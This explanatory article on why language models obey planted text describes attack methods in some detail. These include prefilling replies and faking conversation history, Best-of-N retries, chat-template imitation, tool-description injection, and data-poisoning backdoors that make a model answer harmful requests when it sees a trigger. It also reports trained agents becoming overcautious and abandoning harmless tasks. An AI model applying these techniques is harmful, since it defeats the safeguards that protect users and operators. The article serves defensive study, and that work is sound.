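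Someone who calls the API directly can write any system prompt or leave it out, which also removes whatever safety instructions a finished product would contain. In the Opus 5 tests, the model handled harmful requests better with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, than through the API without one. For single messages, the harmless response rate was 98.54% with the prompt and 96.34% without it. The model also refused slightly more harmless requests with the prompt, 0.47% instead of 0.09%.

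The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because the claude.ai results include only tests in which the model reasoned before answering, while the API results also include tests without reasoning. But Anthropic traced some of the improvement to particular instructions, such as one not to name methods of suicide or self-harm. It recommends that developers who use the API add similar safeguards if their users may include minors, people in distress or bad actors.

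Many chat APIs keep no record between requests, so the application sends the whole conversation each time, and the model treats that history as real. A caller can therefore include a reply that the model never wrote, such as one in which it agreed to help. An attacker can use this to skip the early turns of a gradual escalation, or to present many-shot examples as separate messages instead of a script inside one message.

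Providers can't simply forbid edits to the conversation history, because developers have good reasons to make them. Developers shorten old conversations to save money, remove mistakes, and add sample answers to show the model what format they want.

A careless developer can give the same power to ordinary users. Suppose the airline's web page stores the conversation in the customer's browser and sends the full list of messages back with each question. A customer who knows how to edit the list can add a fake reply in which the chatbot promises a refund, or perhaps a new system message. The airline can prevent this by keeping the conversation on its own server and accepting only the customer's latest message.

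Some services let the caller write the first few words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use this to get an answer in a fixed format. Attackers can use it to get past the point where the model would normally refuse, because safety training mostly affects the opening words. A provider can reject such requests, but nobody can stop a person who runs an open model on their own computer, since that person controls every token the model receives.

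A program can send thousands of versions of the same request. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, it randomly varies a harmful prompt until one version works. If the attempts are independent, even a small chance of success on each one becomes a large chance that at least one of many will succeed.

However, prompts differ a lot in difficulty, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose one prompt has a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt and another has a 0.1% chance. After 100 attempts at each, the first has almost certainly succeeded, while the second has a 90% chance of having failed every time. On average, about 45% of such prompts would remain without success. Assuming that both had the average chance of 5.05% would give an estimate of only 0.6%.

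When many prompts vary in difficulty, the overall success rate can rise slowly over a very large number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted power laws to cumulative attack success rates from Best-of-N results for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models, but not Llama 3 8B. The success rate after ten attempts therefore doesn't show what it would be after ten thousand, though the curve may help to estimate it.

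Estimates of this kind depend on the test set. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded follows the slow law only up to a point. Eventually the hardest prompt is practically the only one left, and the curve then falls exponentially, as it does for any single prompt. This happens later in larger test sets. A small test set could therefore make a model look easier to break through repeated attempts than it would be across the full range of harmful requests.

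Retrying leaves records on the provider's systems. OpenAI says it is more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic ran a cyber test on an earlier version of Opus 5 with its safeguards on. The attacking model could make up to 400 calls, learned when the safeguards had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point to try something else. Anthropic reports a very low success rate. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan failed on all of its example tasks, with 150 attempts at each.

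Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Labunets and colleagues (2025) showed that the scores returned during this training can help an attacker refine a prompt injection.

### Text that imitates the chat template

An attacker who can't choose a message's role may be able to fake one. The model has learned to give more weight to text marked as coming from the system or the user than to tool results. If a web page contains the special tokens that the chat template uses to mark roles, and the application passes them through unchanged, the model may treat the text after them as a new message from the user.

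A careful application encodes a copied marker as ordinary characters when it turns text into tokens, so that only the application itself can produce the real special token. An application that builds its prompt by joining pieces of text may miss this step.

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested how much imitation helps an attacker who controls only a tool result and can't see the user's request or the agent's instructions. They compared a plain planted instruction with the same instruction wrapped in imitation role markers. They also had GPT-4.1 write invented seven-turn conversations in which a user and an assistant gradually agree to carry out the attacker's instruction, so that an attacker with only one chance to insert text could still use escalation.

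The table gives average attack success rates, meaning the share of test cases in which the agent carried out every step of the attacker's task. The averages cover six open models on two sets of agent tasks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

| Planted text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 15% | 5% |
| Instruction with imitation markers | 46% | 32% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 8% | 20% |
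| Invented conversation with imitation markers | 52% | 39% |

The averages cover models with very different results. On InjecAgent, imitation markers raised the rate for GLM-4.5 from 0% to 57.3%, but for Grok-2 only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because Grok-2's template has weaker markers, so imitating them gives the injected text less authority. On AgentDojo, an invented conversation without any imitation markers succeeded against Qwen-3 in 60.9% of cases, so neutralising the markers would not have prevented those attacks.

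The attack can also disrupt the user's own task. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3 completed 50.9% of user tasks with plain planted instructions but only 28.3% with imitation markers. Some victims would probably notice something had gone wrong.

Companies with closed models don't usually publish their templates, so an attacker has to guess. A template from a related open model can be close enough. On AgentDojo, using the template of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. Guessing can also lower the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted instruction in an average of 5.0% of cases across the seven templates tested, compared with 8.2% for plain text.

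Chang and colleagues found that inexact copies of role markers still worked better than plain text, so a filter that deletes only exact markers isn't enough. The finding also suggests that some of the effect comes from the text's resemblance to a template rather than from the special tokens. If so, correct encoding will reduce the problem without removing it.

### Tools from outside servers

Agents increasingly use tools run by someone other than their developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives applications a common way to connect to such tools. An MCP server sends the application a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. These descriptions go into the model's context window, along with the results of any tool calls.

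Tool results carry the same risk as web pages. The server's operator can put instructions in them, and so can anyone whose text the tool returns. For example, an honest company may run a server that fetches customer reviews, and one of those reviews may contain malicious instructions.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious place to hide instructions because they look like part of the software. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing assistant connects to an outside server that converts currencies. The tool's description could explain what the tool does and then add that every request must include the company's latest supplier quotes. The application typically loads the description before the user asks anything, so the text can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool.

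The model has good reason to follow a tool's description, since that is how it learns to use the tool. An employee who approves the connection may see only the tool's name, and the server's operator can change the description later. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by saving the approved description and requiring a new review if it changes. It could also have ordinary code check what information each call sends.

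An agent told to ignore every instruction from a tool would be much less useful. Wang and colleagues point out that real agents often have to decide what to do based on what they find while working, such as a configuration file, and that most tests omit these tasks. Anthropic uses probes in many of its products to inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. An application that relies on such checks should also apply them to tool descriptions.

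### The channels compared

The roles in this table are the usual ones, but the application determines where each piece of text goes. A developer who pastes a web page into the system prompt gives the page's author the most trusted role.

| Channel | Who can write there | Role the text gets | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The user | User | The user, the developer and the model's provider |
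| Pasted text, or a link that fills in the chat box | A third party, though the user sends it | User | The user, if they read it before sending; the developer and the provider |
| System prompt | The developer, or anyone who calls the model directly | System | The developer and the provider, but usually not the user |
| Conversation history sent through an API | The caller, and sometimes a product's user | User or assistant, as labelled by the caller | The developer, who can compare it with a stored copy; the provider, which may have no copy |
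| Start of the answer, where the service allows it | The caller | Assistant | The caller and the provider |
| Documents and web pages | Anyone who can get a file into the store or publish a page | Tool or user | The developer and the provider; the user may see the original but rarely the extracted text |
| Saved memories | The assistant, sometimes from text that a third party planted | Often system or user | The developer, and the user if the product displays them |
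| Tool descriptions | The operator of the tool server | Tool definition, often placed near the system prompt | The developer, and the user if the application displays them |
| Tool results | The server's operator, and anyone whose text the tool returns | Tool | The developer and the provider; the user in some products |

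## Why does a model obey text it was only meant to read?

A chat template can mark a web page as a tool result, but the marker itself doesn't stop the model from obeying instructions on the page. Developers train the model to treat text after a tool marker as information and text after a user marker as a request. The model learns this distinction from examples, much as it learns grammar, and can fail to apply it.

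### One sequence and one calculation

A language model uses its input to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the input and repeats the calculation. When the purchasing assistant answers the buyer's question about pumps, this calculation processes the developer's rules, the question and the supplier's brochure together.

A model moves information between tokens through attention. For each token, it scores the tokens that came before and turns the scores into weights that add up to one, with larger weights giving a token more influence. The model reserves no share of the weight for the system prompt, so a sentence in the brochure can receive as much weight as the developer's rules. Wang and colleagues describe planted text as competing with the system prompt for attention. They attribute the weakness to a lack of privilege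 isolation between inputs with different levels of trust. An operating system, by contrast, can stop one program from changing another's memory, regardless of what the first program contains.

Role markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and they affect the output through the same weights. Training can give them a strong influence, but no separate mechanism enforces them.

Developers also can't stop a model from processing the orders in a document. To summarise an email requesting an invoice by Friday, the model has to recognise the request. Reporting the request and acting on it start from the same reading of the email and differ only in what the model writes next.

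### Where the comparison with databases breaks down

Parameterised queries can reliably prevent SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after. The database interprets a command such as "find the customer whose name is ___" before it receives the name. If a visitor types a command to delete records instead of a name, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds no match.

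In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. He had noticed that many security professionals with web application experience assumed the two were alike. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can keep them separate. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking the data, training the model to give instructions priority and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

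David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Marvin, the email assistant, fits this description because it can open its owner's mailbox and the attacker can't. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit what the model can do with ordinary code, and to consider whether a language model is suitable if the remaining risk is too high.

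The comparison also fails because SQL has a formal grammar that defines exactly what counts as a command, while in English a plain statement can have the same effect as an order. The most successful texts in the PoisonedRAG experiments contained false information and no instructions. A perfect boundary between instructions and data wouldn't have stopped those texts, just as a parameterised query doesn't stop someone from entering a false address.

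David C still draws a lesson from SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Their habits improved only after a decade of breaches. He worries that companies are now adding language models to most applications with the same lack of protection.

### How models represent roles internally

Even without an enforced boundary, training might have taught models to track where text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for signs of this in models' activations, the numbers a model computes for each token.

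Researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the assistant's answer and the assistant's private reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's role from its activations. Because every role had the same passages, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

Next, they took user messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool markers, as if they had come from a web page. On four open models, the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. If the markers determined how the model represented the text, the probe should have classified nearly all of it as tool output.

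In a separate test on one conversation about gardening, the probe put the average probability that the assistant's reasoning was reasoning at 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the role markers, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers. Writing style and role markers therefore seem to produce much the same internal signal, and style has the larger effect when they conflict. This may be why rough imitations of a chat template worked in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

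A signal inside a model doesn't necessarily affect what the model does, so Ye and colleagues compared it with the results of attacks. They planted an instruction to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, using 212 templates to present the same instruction in different ways. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the instruction as least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the instruction as most like user text. Templates that simply claimed the text came from the user made up 24% of all the templates, but all of the top 5% by the probe's user score.

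The researchers also tested text that imitated a model's private reasoning and gave a reason to comply with a harmful request. This text succeeded 61% of the time, but the rate fell to 10% when they rewrote the same argument in a different style. Absurd reasons succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, which suggests that the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

These results don't fully explain how models respond to planted instructions. In another of the paper's tests, a plain instruction in a web page, even though written to look like a user's command, succeeded no more than 2% of the time against most models. Ye and colleagues argue that the models have memorised common attacks and would fail against unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but they infer it mainly from the probe results and from the success of new attacks on models with good test scores. They probed only four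 models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles better.

### Few examples of instructions to ignore

After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model only continues text. Ye and colleagues note that it might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?". Developers then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good responses. In these examples, the model is typically meant to follow the instruction. It seldom sees examples where a document contains an order and the response uses the document but ignores the order, unless developers add them on purpose.

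Ordinary training conversations also give the model little reason to rely on role markers. Text with user markers nearly always sounds like a user wrote it, so a model that relies on style will usually get the role right. Ye and colleagues had to design their probe around this overlap between markers and style, and the overlap may also explain their findings.

Ye and colleagues found a similar shortcut for system prompts, which normally come first. The internal signal for system text weakened the further a token was from the start of the input, and inserting system markers later did not change this. They suggest that this is why system prompts lose priority as they get longer. If a developer puts the most important rule at the end of a very long system prompt, the model may therefore give it less weight.

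Developers can add the missing examples, as newer training methods such as the instruction hierarchy do, but the right behaviour is harder to teach than refusal. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse. Marvin has to ignore the order in one email and still summarise all five emails. A common training method gives the agent one point if it finishes the user's task without following the planted instruction, and zero otherwise. An agent that ignores the instruction but gives up on the task gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't indicate which mistake the agent made.

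Training can also make an agent too cautious. He et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy correct actions when planted instructions were present, using two sets of attacks. The original model completed 40% of 97 tasks that contained no attack, while the trained versions completed 15% and 16%. The researchers think the agents may have learned to stop whenever a document contained something phrased as an order, as many harmless documents do.

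### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Safety training also has gaps, which matter most for jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why safety-trained models still gave harmful answers.

The first explanation is called competing objectives. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text in a likely way, instruction tuning rewards it for doing what the user asks, and safety training rewards it for refusing some requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation. The model then has to go against one part of its training to satisfy another.

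Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used or collected in their own safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of them without an attack, seven when the prompt also told it to begin with an enthusiastic agreement, and two when the prompt asked for a neutral greeting instead. Another attack, which prohibited the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on eight requests, while a version with the rules reversed succeeded on none. The control prompts had much the same form as the attacks, so the content of the added instructions seems to have made the difference, though each result rests on only 32 requests.

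The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to understand a kind of input without learning to refuse harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 12. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable to this attack than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only one request, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoded text.

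Training against one type of attack didn't protect a model from the others. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on it failed, and it even refused a harmless question presented in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested succeeded. Combining attacks also made them more effective. Three simple attacks that succeeded against Claude on 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests succeeded on 66% when used together. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that combining attacks that a model resists individually can take it outside the range its safety training covers.

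Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data alone wouldn't solve either problem. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an earlier model, with a formula that rewarded preferred answers, penalized moving too far from the original model, and preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The formula therefore included the trade-off between safety and the earlier training. Larger models also gain new abilities, and safety training has to cover each of them.

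The researchers couldn't inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they confirmed their explanations only indirectly, by designing attacks that should work if the explanations were right. Those models are long out of date, so the results can't show how vulnerable current models are. But the same gap can appear whenever a model gains an ability that its safety training doesn't cover.

### Safety training that stops after a few words

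In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training can leave a model's predictions almost unchanged for most of a long answer. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the base versions, which had only been pretrained. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token.

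They compared the two models' predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P*(*t*) and *Q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to a possible next token *t*, the divergence is the sum of *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens of an answer than for later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how answers began.

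Changing the first few words of a model's answers is enough to make it pass an ordinary safety test. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers began each answer with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give the requested help.

The probability of a whole answer shows why this protection is fragile. Call the tokens of a harmful answer *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on. The model's probability of producing the answer is

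*P*(*h*₁) × *P*(*h*₂ | *h*₁) × *P*(*h*₃ | *h*₁, *h*₂) × …

Safety training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If an attacker supplies *h*₁, that factor disappears and the later ones are still high. The safety-trained Llama 2 continued with harmful content 42% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when they supplied 40.

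The effect stops so early because of the training data. People who write sample answers don't normally start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

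Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples of such recoveries, in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. After further training on these and on ordinary requests, Llama 2 continued a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 4.5% when given the first 40. The training had less effect on an attack that adds a mathematically optimised string to the request, whose success rate on the same benchmark fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Someone who could fine-tune the model on harmful examples could still break its safety training.

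Later research also indicates that safety training can affect more than the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on three models. The staged method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one.

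*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's activations become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are much easier to detect by inserting the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn than by looking at the answer's own tokens. A model can therefore carry usable information that its answer is harmful and still keep writing it.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

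Developers often prepare an agent for planted instructions with an automated tool that writes attacks, keeps the ones that succeed and trains the agent on them. He et al. found that more successful attacks don't always produce a more resistant agent.

Researchers compared two attack-writing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning, which rewards a tool when its attack works and makes it more likely to write similar ones. The researchers ran each tool on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

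They trained copies of each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy correct actions. In reinforcement learning, it tried tasks itself and received a score. They then tested every copy on 40 new pairs of tasks, using three attacks that weren't in the training data. One imitated chat templates, and the other two revised their text over about 250 attempts per pair. For each copy, the table gives the success rate of the most effective attack, which is the share of the 40 pairs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

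| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. The first difference is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11, but the others are only one or two tasks out of 40. For Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of a larger collection.

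Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose these 40 pairs because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen model. The percentages therefore don't measure the risk in ordinary use. They also come from comparing one trained agent with another, so they don't show that training made either agent easier to hijack.

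He et al. think the likely cause is repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its tool met the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on the results may see thousands of attacks but learn to resist only a few strategies.

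To check this, the researchers used a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful attack, and grouped similar descriptions together. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. This score should keep rising if a tool keeps finding useful new strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. The researchers' own tool, which receives an extra reward for new strategies, reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

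This supports their explanation, but the score depends on a language model's judgement, and their tool was trained with rewards based on the same kind of score. RL-Hammer and PISmith also differ in other ways that could have affected the training data. Even so, the number of successful attacks in a training set is a poor guide to how many different strategies it covers, so a vendor who advertises the number of attacks should also be able to give the number of strategies.

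### When someone plants the weakness in advance

An attacker can also create a weakness deliberately by poisoning the model's training data. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples train the model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, which the attacker adds later. Ordinary safety tests will probably miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

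Developers collect much of their pretraining data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text.

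Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to the training data and trained each setup three times, for 72 models in total. To detect gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack.

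A model can produce gibberish without breaking a safety rule. The paper's fine-tuning experiments come closer to overriding guardrails. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of harmless requests, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and received harmful answers. The resulting models complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger and still refused those that didn't. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. However, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, and the researchers say that how feasible this is has been less well studied.

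The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a finished commercial assistant ignore its safety training. Anthropic describes the pretraining backdoors as simple ones "designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and they didn't go through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A separate experiment used a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. How long it lasted depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, in ways they couldn't explain.

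An attacker who uses a backdoor has to get text into the training data and then get the trigger into the model's input. Marvin's attacker only had to get text into the input. Prompt injection would therefore still work against a model trained entirely on clean data, and poisoning is an additional risk.

### Is the flaw unfixable?

Better training reduces some of these weaknesses. Training on recovery examples made Llama 2's refusals reach deeper into its answers. Developers can also collect attacks by strategy instead of counting them, and extend safety training to cover new abilities. Reading all input as one sequence makes planted-text attacks possible, but how often they work varies widely between models. In Shah's tests with logs, Llama 3.3 70B usually issued the planted command and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

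A low success rate for one set of attacks doesn't show that a model has learned a reliable boundary. GPT-5.6, a strong recent model, still often gave the result the attacker wanted in Liu and colleagues' tests with long documents. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences. A model may have learned to recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues believe, and fail when an attacker tries something else.

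Nobody cited here has proved that a model can't learn to separate instructions from data, so the evidence doesn't show that the flaw is unfixable by design. David C says only that complete prevention may never be possible. Wei and colleagues argued that greater scale alone wouldn't be enough, which doesn't rule out a fix through changes in how developers train models. Ye and colleagues found badly blurred roles in four models, but they treat cleaner separation as an open research problem. Other researchers are trying to build role information into the model's internal representation of each token.

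Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model won't obey text it was only meant to read. A parameterised query always keeps a visitor's text from becoming a command, even if the visitor tries a million variations. Training can only make a model's failures rare, so an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. That risk might be acceptable for an assistant that can only suggest pumps, but much less so for one that can pay the supplier.

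## Why does content moderation miss adversarial prompts?

In addition to training, many developers check text as it enters and leaves the model. A guard model scores each piece of text and blocks it if the score is too high, much like the classifiers that websites use against spam and abuse. This works best when hostile text looks different from ordinary text, but planted instructions often look ordinary.

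### Four places to put a filter

Marvin's developer could put a filter in any of four places. A filter on the owner's input wouldn't flag a request to summarise five emails, because the attack isn't in the request. Input filters mainly help against jailbreaks and direct injection.

A filter on tool results would scan a hostile email, but it would also scan ordinary emails, which often contain requests. It therefore has to distinguish instructions meant for the assistant from those meant for the inbox's owner.

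A filter on the output would scan Marvin's summary, which may be accurate and polite even if Marvin has also forwarded the mailbox. A check on actions would inspect the forwarding call before it runs, but would need other information, such as a list of approved addresses, to distinguish that call from one the owner wanted.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) describes published defences at several of these points, from classifiers that clean incoming text to rules that limit an agent's actions regardless of the model's output. A vendor who advertises "content moderation" could mean any of these defences, so a buyer should ask which text the filter reads.

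### Training a guard model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic trains guard models against jailbreaks. Training starts with a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns. Finally, they add harmless requests and answers from outside contractors, and fine-tune a language model to tell harmful text from harmless text.

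The filter on the model's output has to work quickly, because a chatbot shows its answer while still writing it. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t* and θ is the threshold, the software stops the answer the first time *p*ₜ exceeds θ.

Moderation can also fail because of a bug in the software around the classifier. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant who seemed to have beaten the classifier had actually benefited from this error.

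### Choosing the threshold

Lowering θ catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Developers often decide first how many false alarms they can accept, then set θ to match, which determines the share of attacks caught. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, sets most of its thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

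Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Automated checks run on every request to the model, and Anthropic tells developers that these checks are "tuned first for robustness". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests it believes are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may still reach only harmless material. The software sends blocked requests to a less capable model, so a false alarm usually gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer.

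Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same and that the work was routine defence. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Better training examples can sometimes reduce false alarms without simply moving the threshold. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research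 with both peaceful and harmful uses.

### Nothing offensive to find

A planted instruction may contain nothing a harm classifier would flag. "Mark this email as read" could hide a bank's fraud warning from Marvin's owner, but it contains no violence, abuse or dangerous chemistry.

In many of the attacks in INFUSE, a set of tests for command-line agents, the attacker wants the agent to make changes that look like routine maintenance and that programmers also make for good reasons. Examples include lowering a version number in a project file, giving administrator rights to a service account, and turning off the emails that report on scheduled jobs.

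Harmful content is harmful largely because of what it says, but an instruction counts as hijacking only if it leads the model to do something the user didn't want. Even a filter that understood the text perfectly couldn't classify an instruction without knowing where it came from and what the user had asked for.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 attack papers and found that 30 described attacks meant to corrupt what the model does, mostly by hijacking its goal or its actions. They describe this as a shift away from attacks that produce unsafe content. They left out jailbreak papers, which must account for some of the difference, but the count still suggests that most prompt injections don't need the unsafe content that a moderation filter is designed to detect.

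A filter that looks for commands instead would still miss planted false statements, unless it knew that they were false.

### Filters built for chat

Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen Guard, two guard models that developers often use as ready-made filters. Both were built to judge the safety of chat. The researchers placed each model between an agent and its environment to screen files, terminal output and other material before the agent read them. They prompted it for a one-word verdict on whether the text was meant to override instructions or introduce malicious behaviour. If the verdict was "malicious", the software replaced the text with a notice that it had been blocked.

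These tests covered five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which another language model judged that the planted instruction had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. It averaged 58.2% without a defence, 43.8% with Qwen Guard and 44.0% with Llama Guard.

The guards therefore reduced successful attacks by about a quarter at most, and even that figure may be too high. For one of the five models, the undefended runs left out three of the ten tasks, but the guarded runs included them. Across the whole benchmark, attacks succeeded less often on those three tasks than on the other seven, so this mismatch would make the guards look more effective.

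The result also depends on how the researchers used the guards. These models were trained to judge chat, but the researchers asked them a different question about an unfamiliar kind of text, and they don't separate the effects of the two changes. A classifier trained on terminal output and planted instructions might do much better. The test is most relevant to developers who plan to add a chat filter to an agent without retraining the filter.

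Shah's experiment gives clearer evidence that format matters, since two commercial filters caught almost none of the planted commands until he removed the log formatting.

### When the filter reads less than the model

Companies usually want a guard model to be small, because it has to check a lot of text cheaply. It may therefore be less capable than the model it protects. If the main model can process a language or encoding that the guard model can't, the guard model may pass instructions that the main model then follows. This resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues found in safety training. Sharma and colleagues translated their training examples partly to cover more kinds of input, but this only helps with the languages and formats they included.

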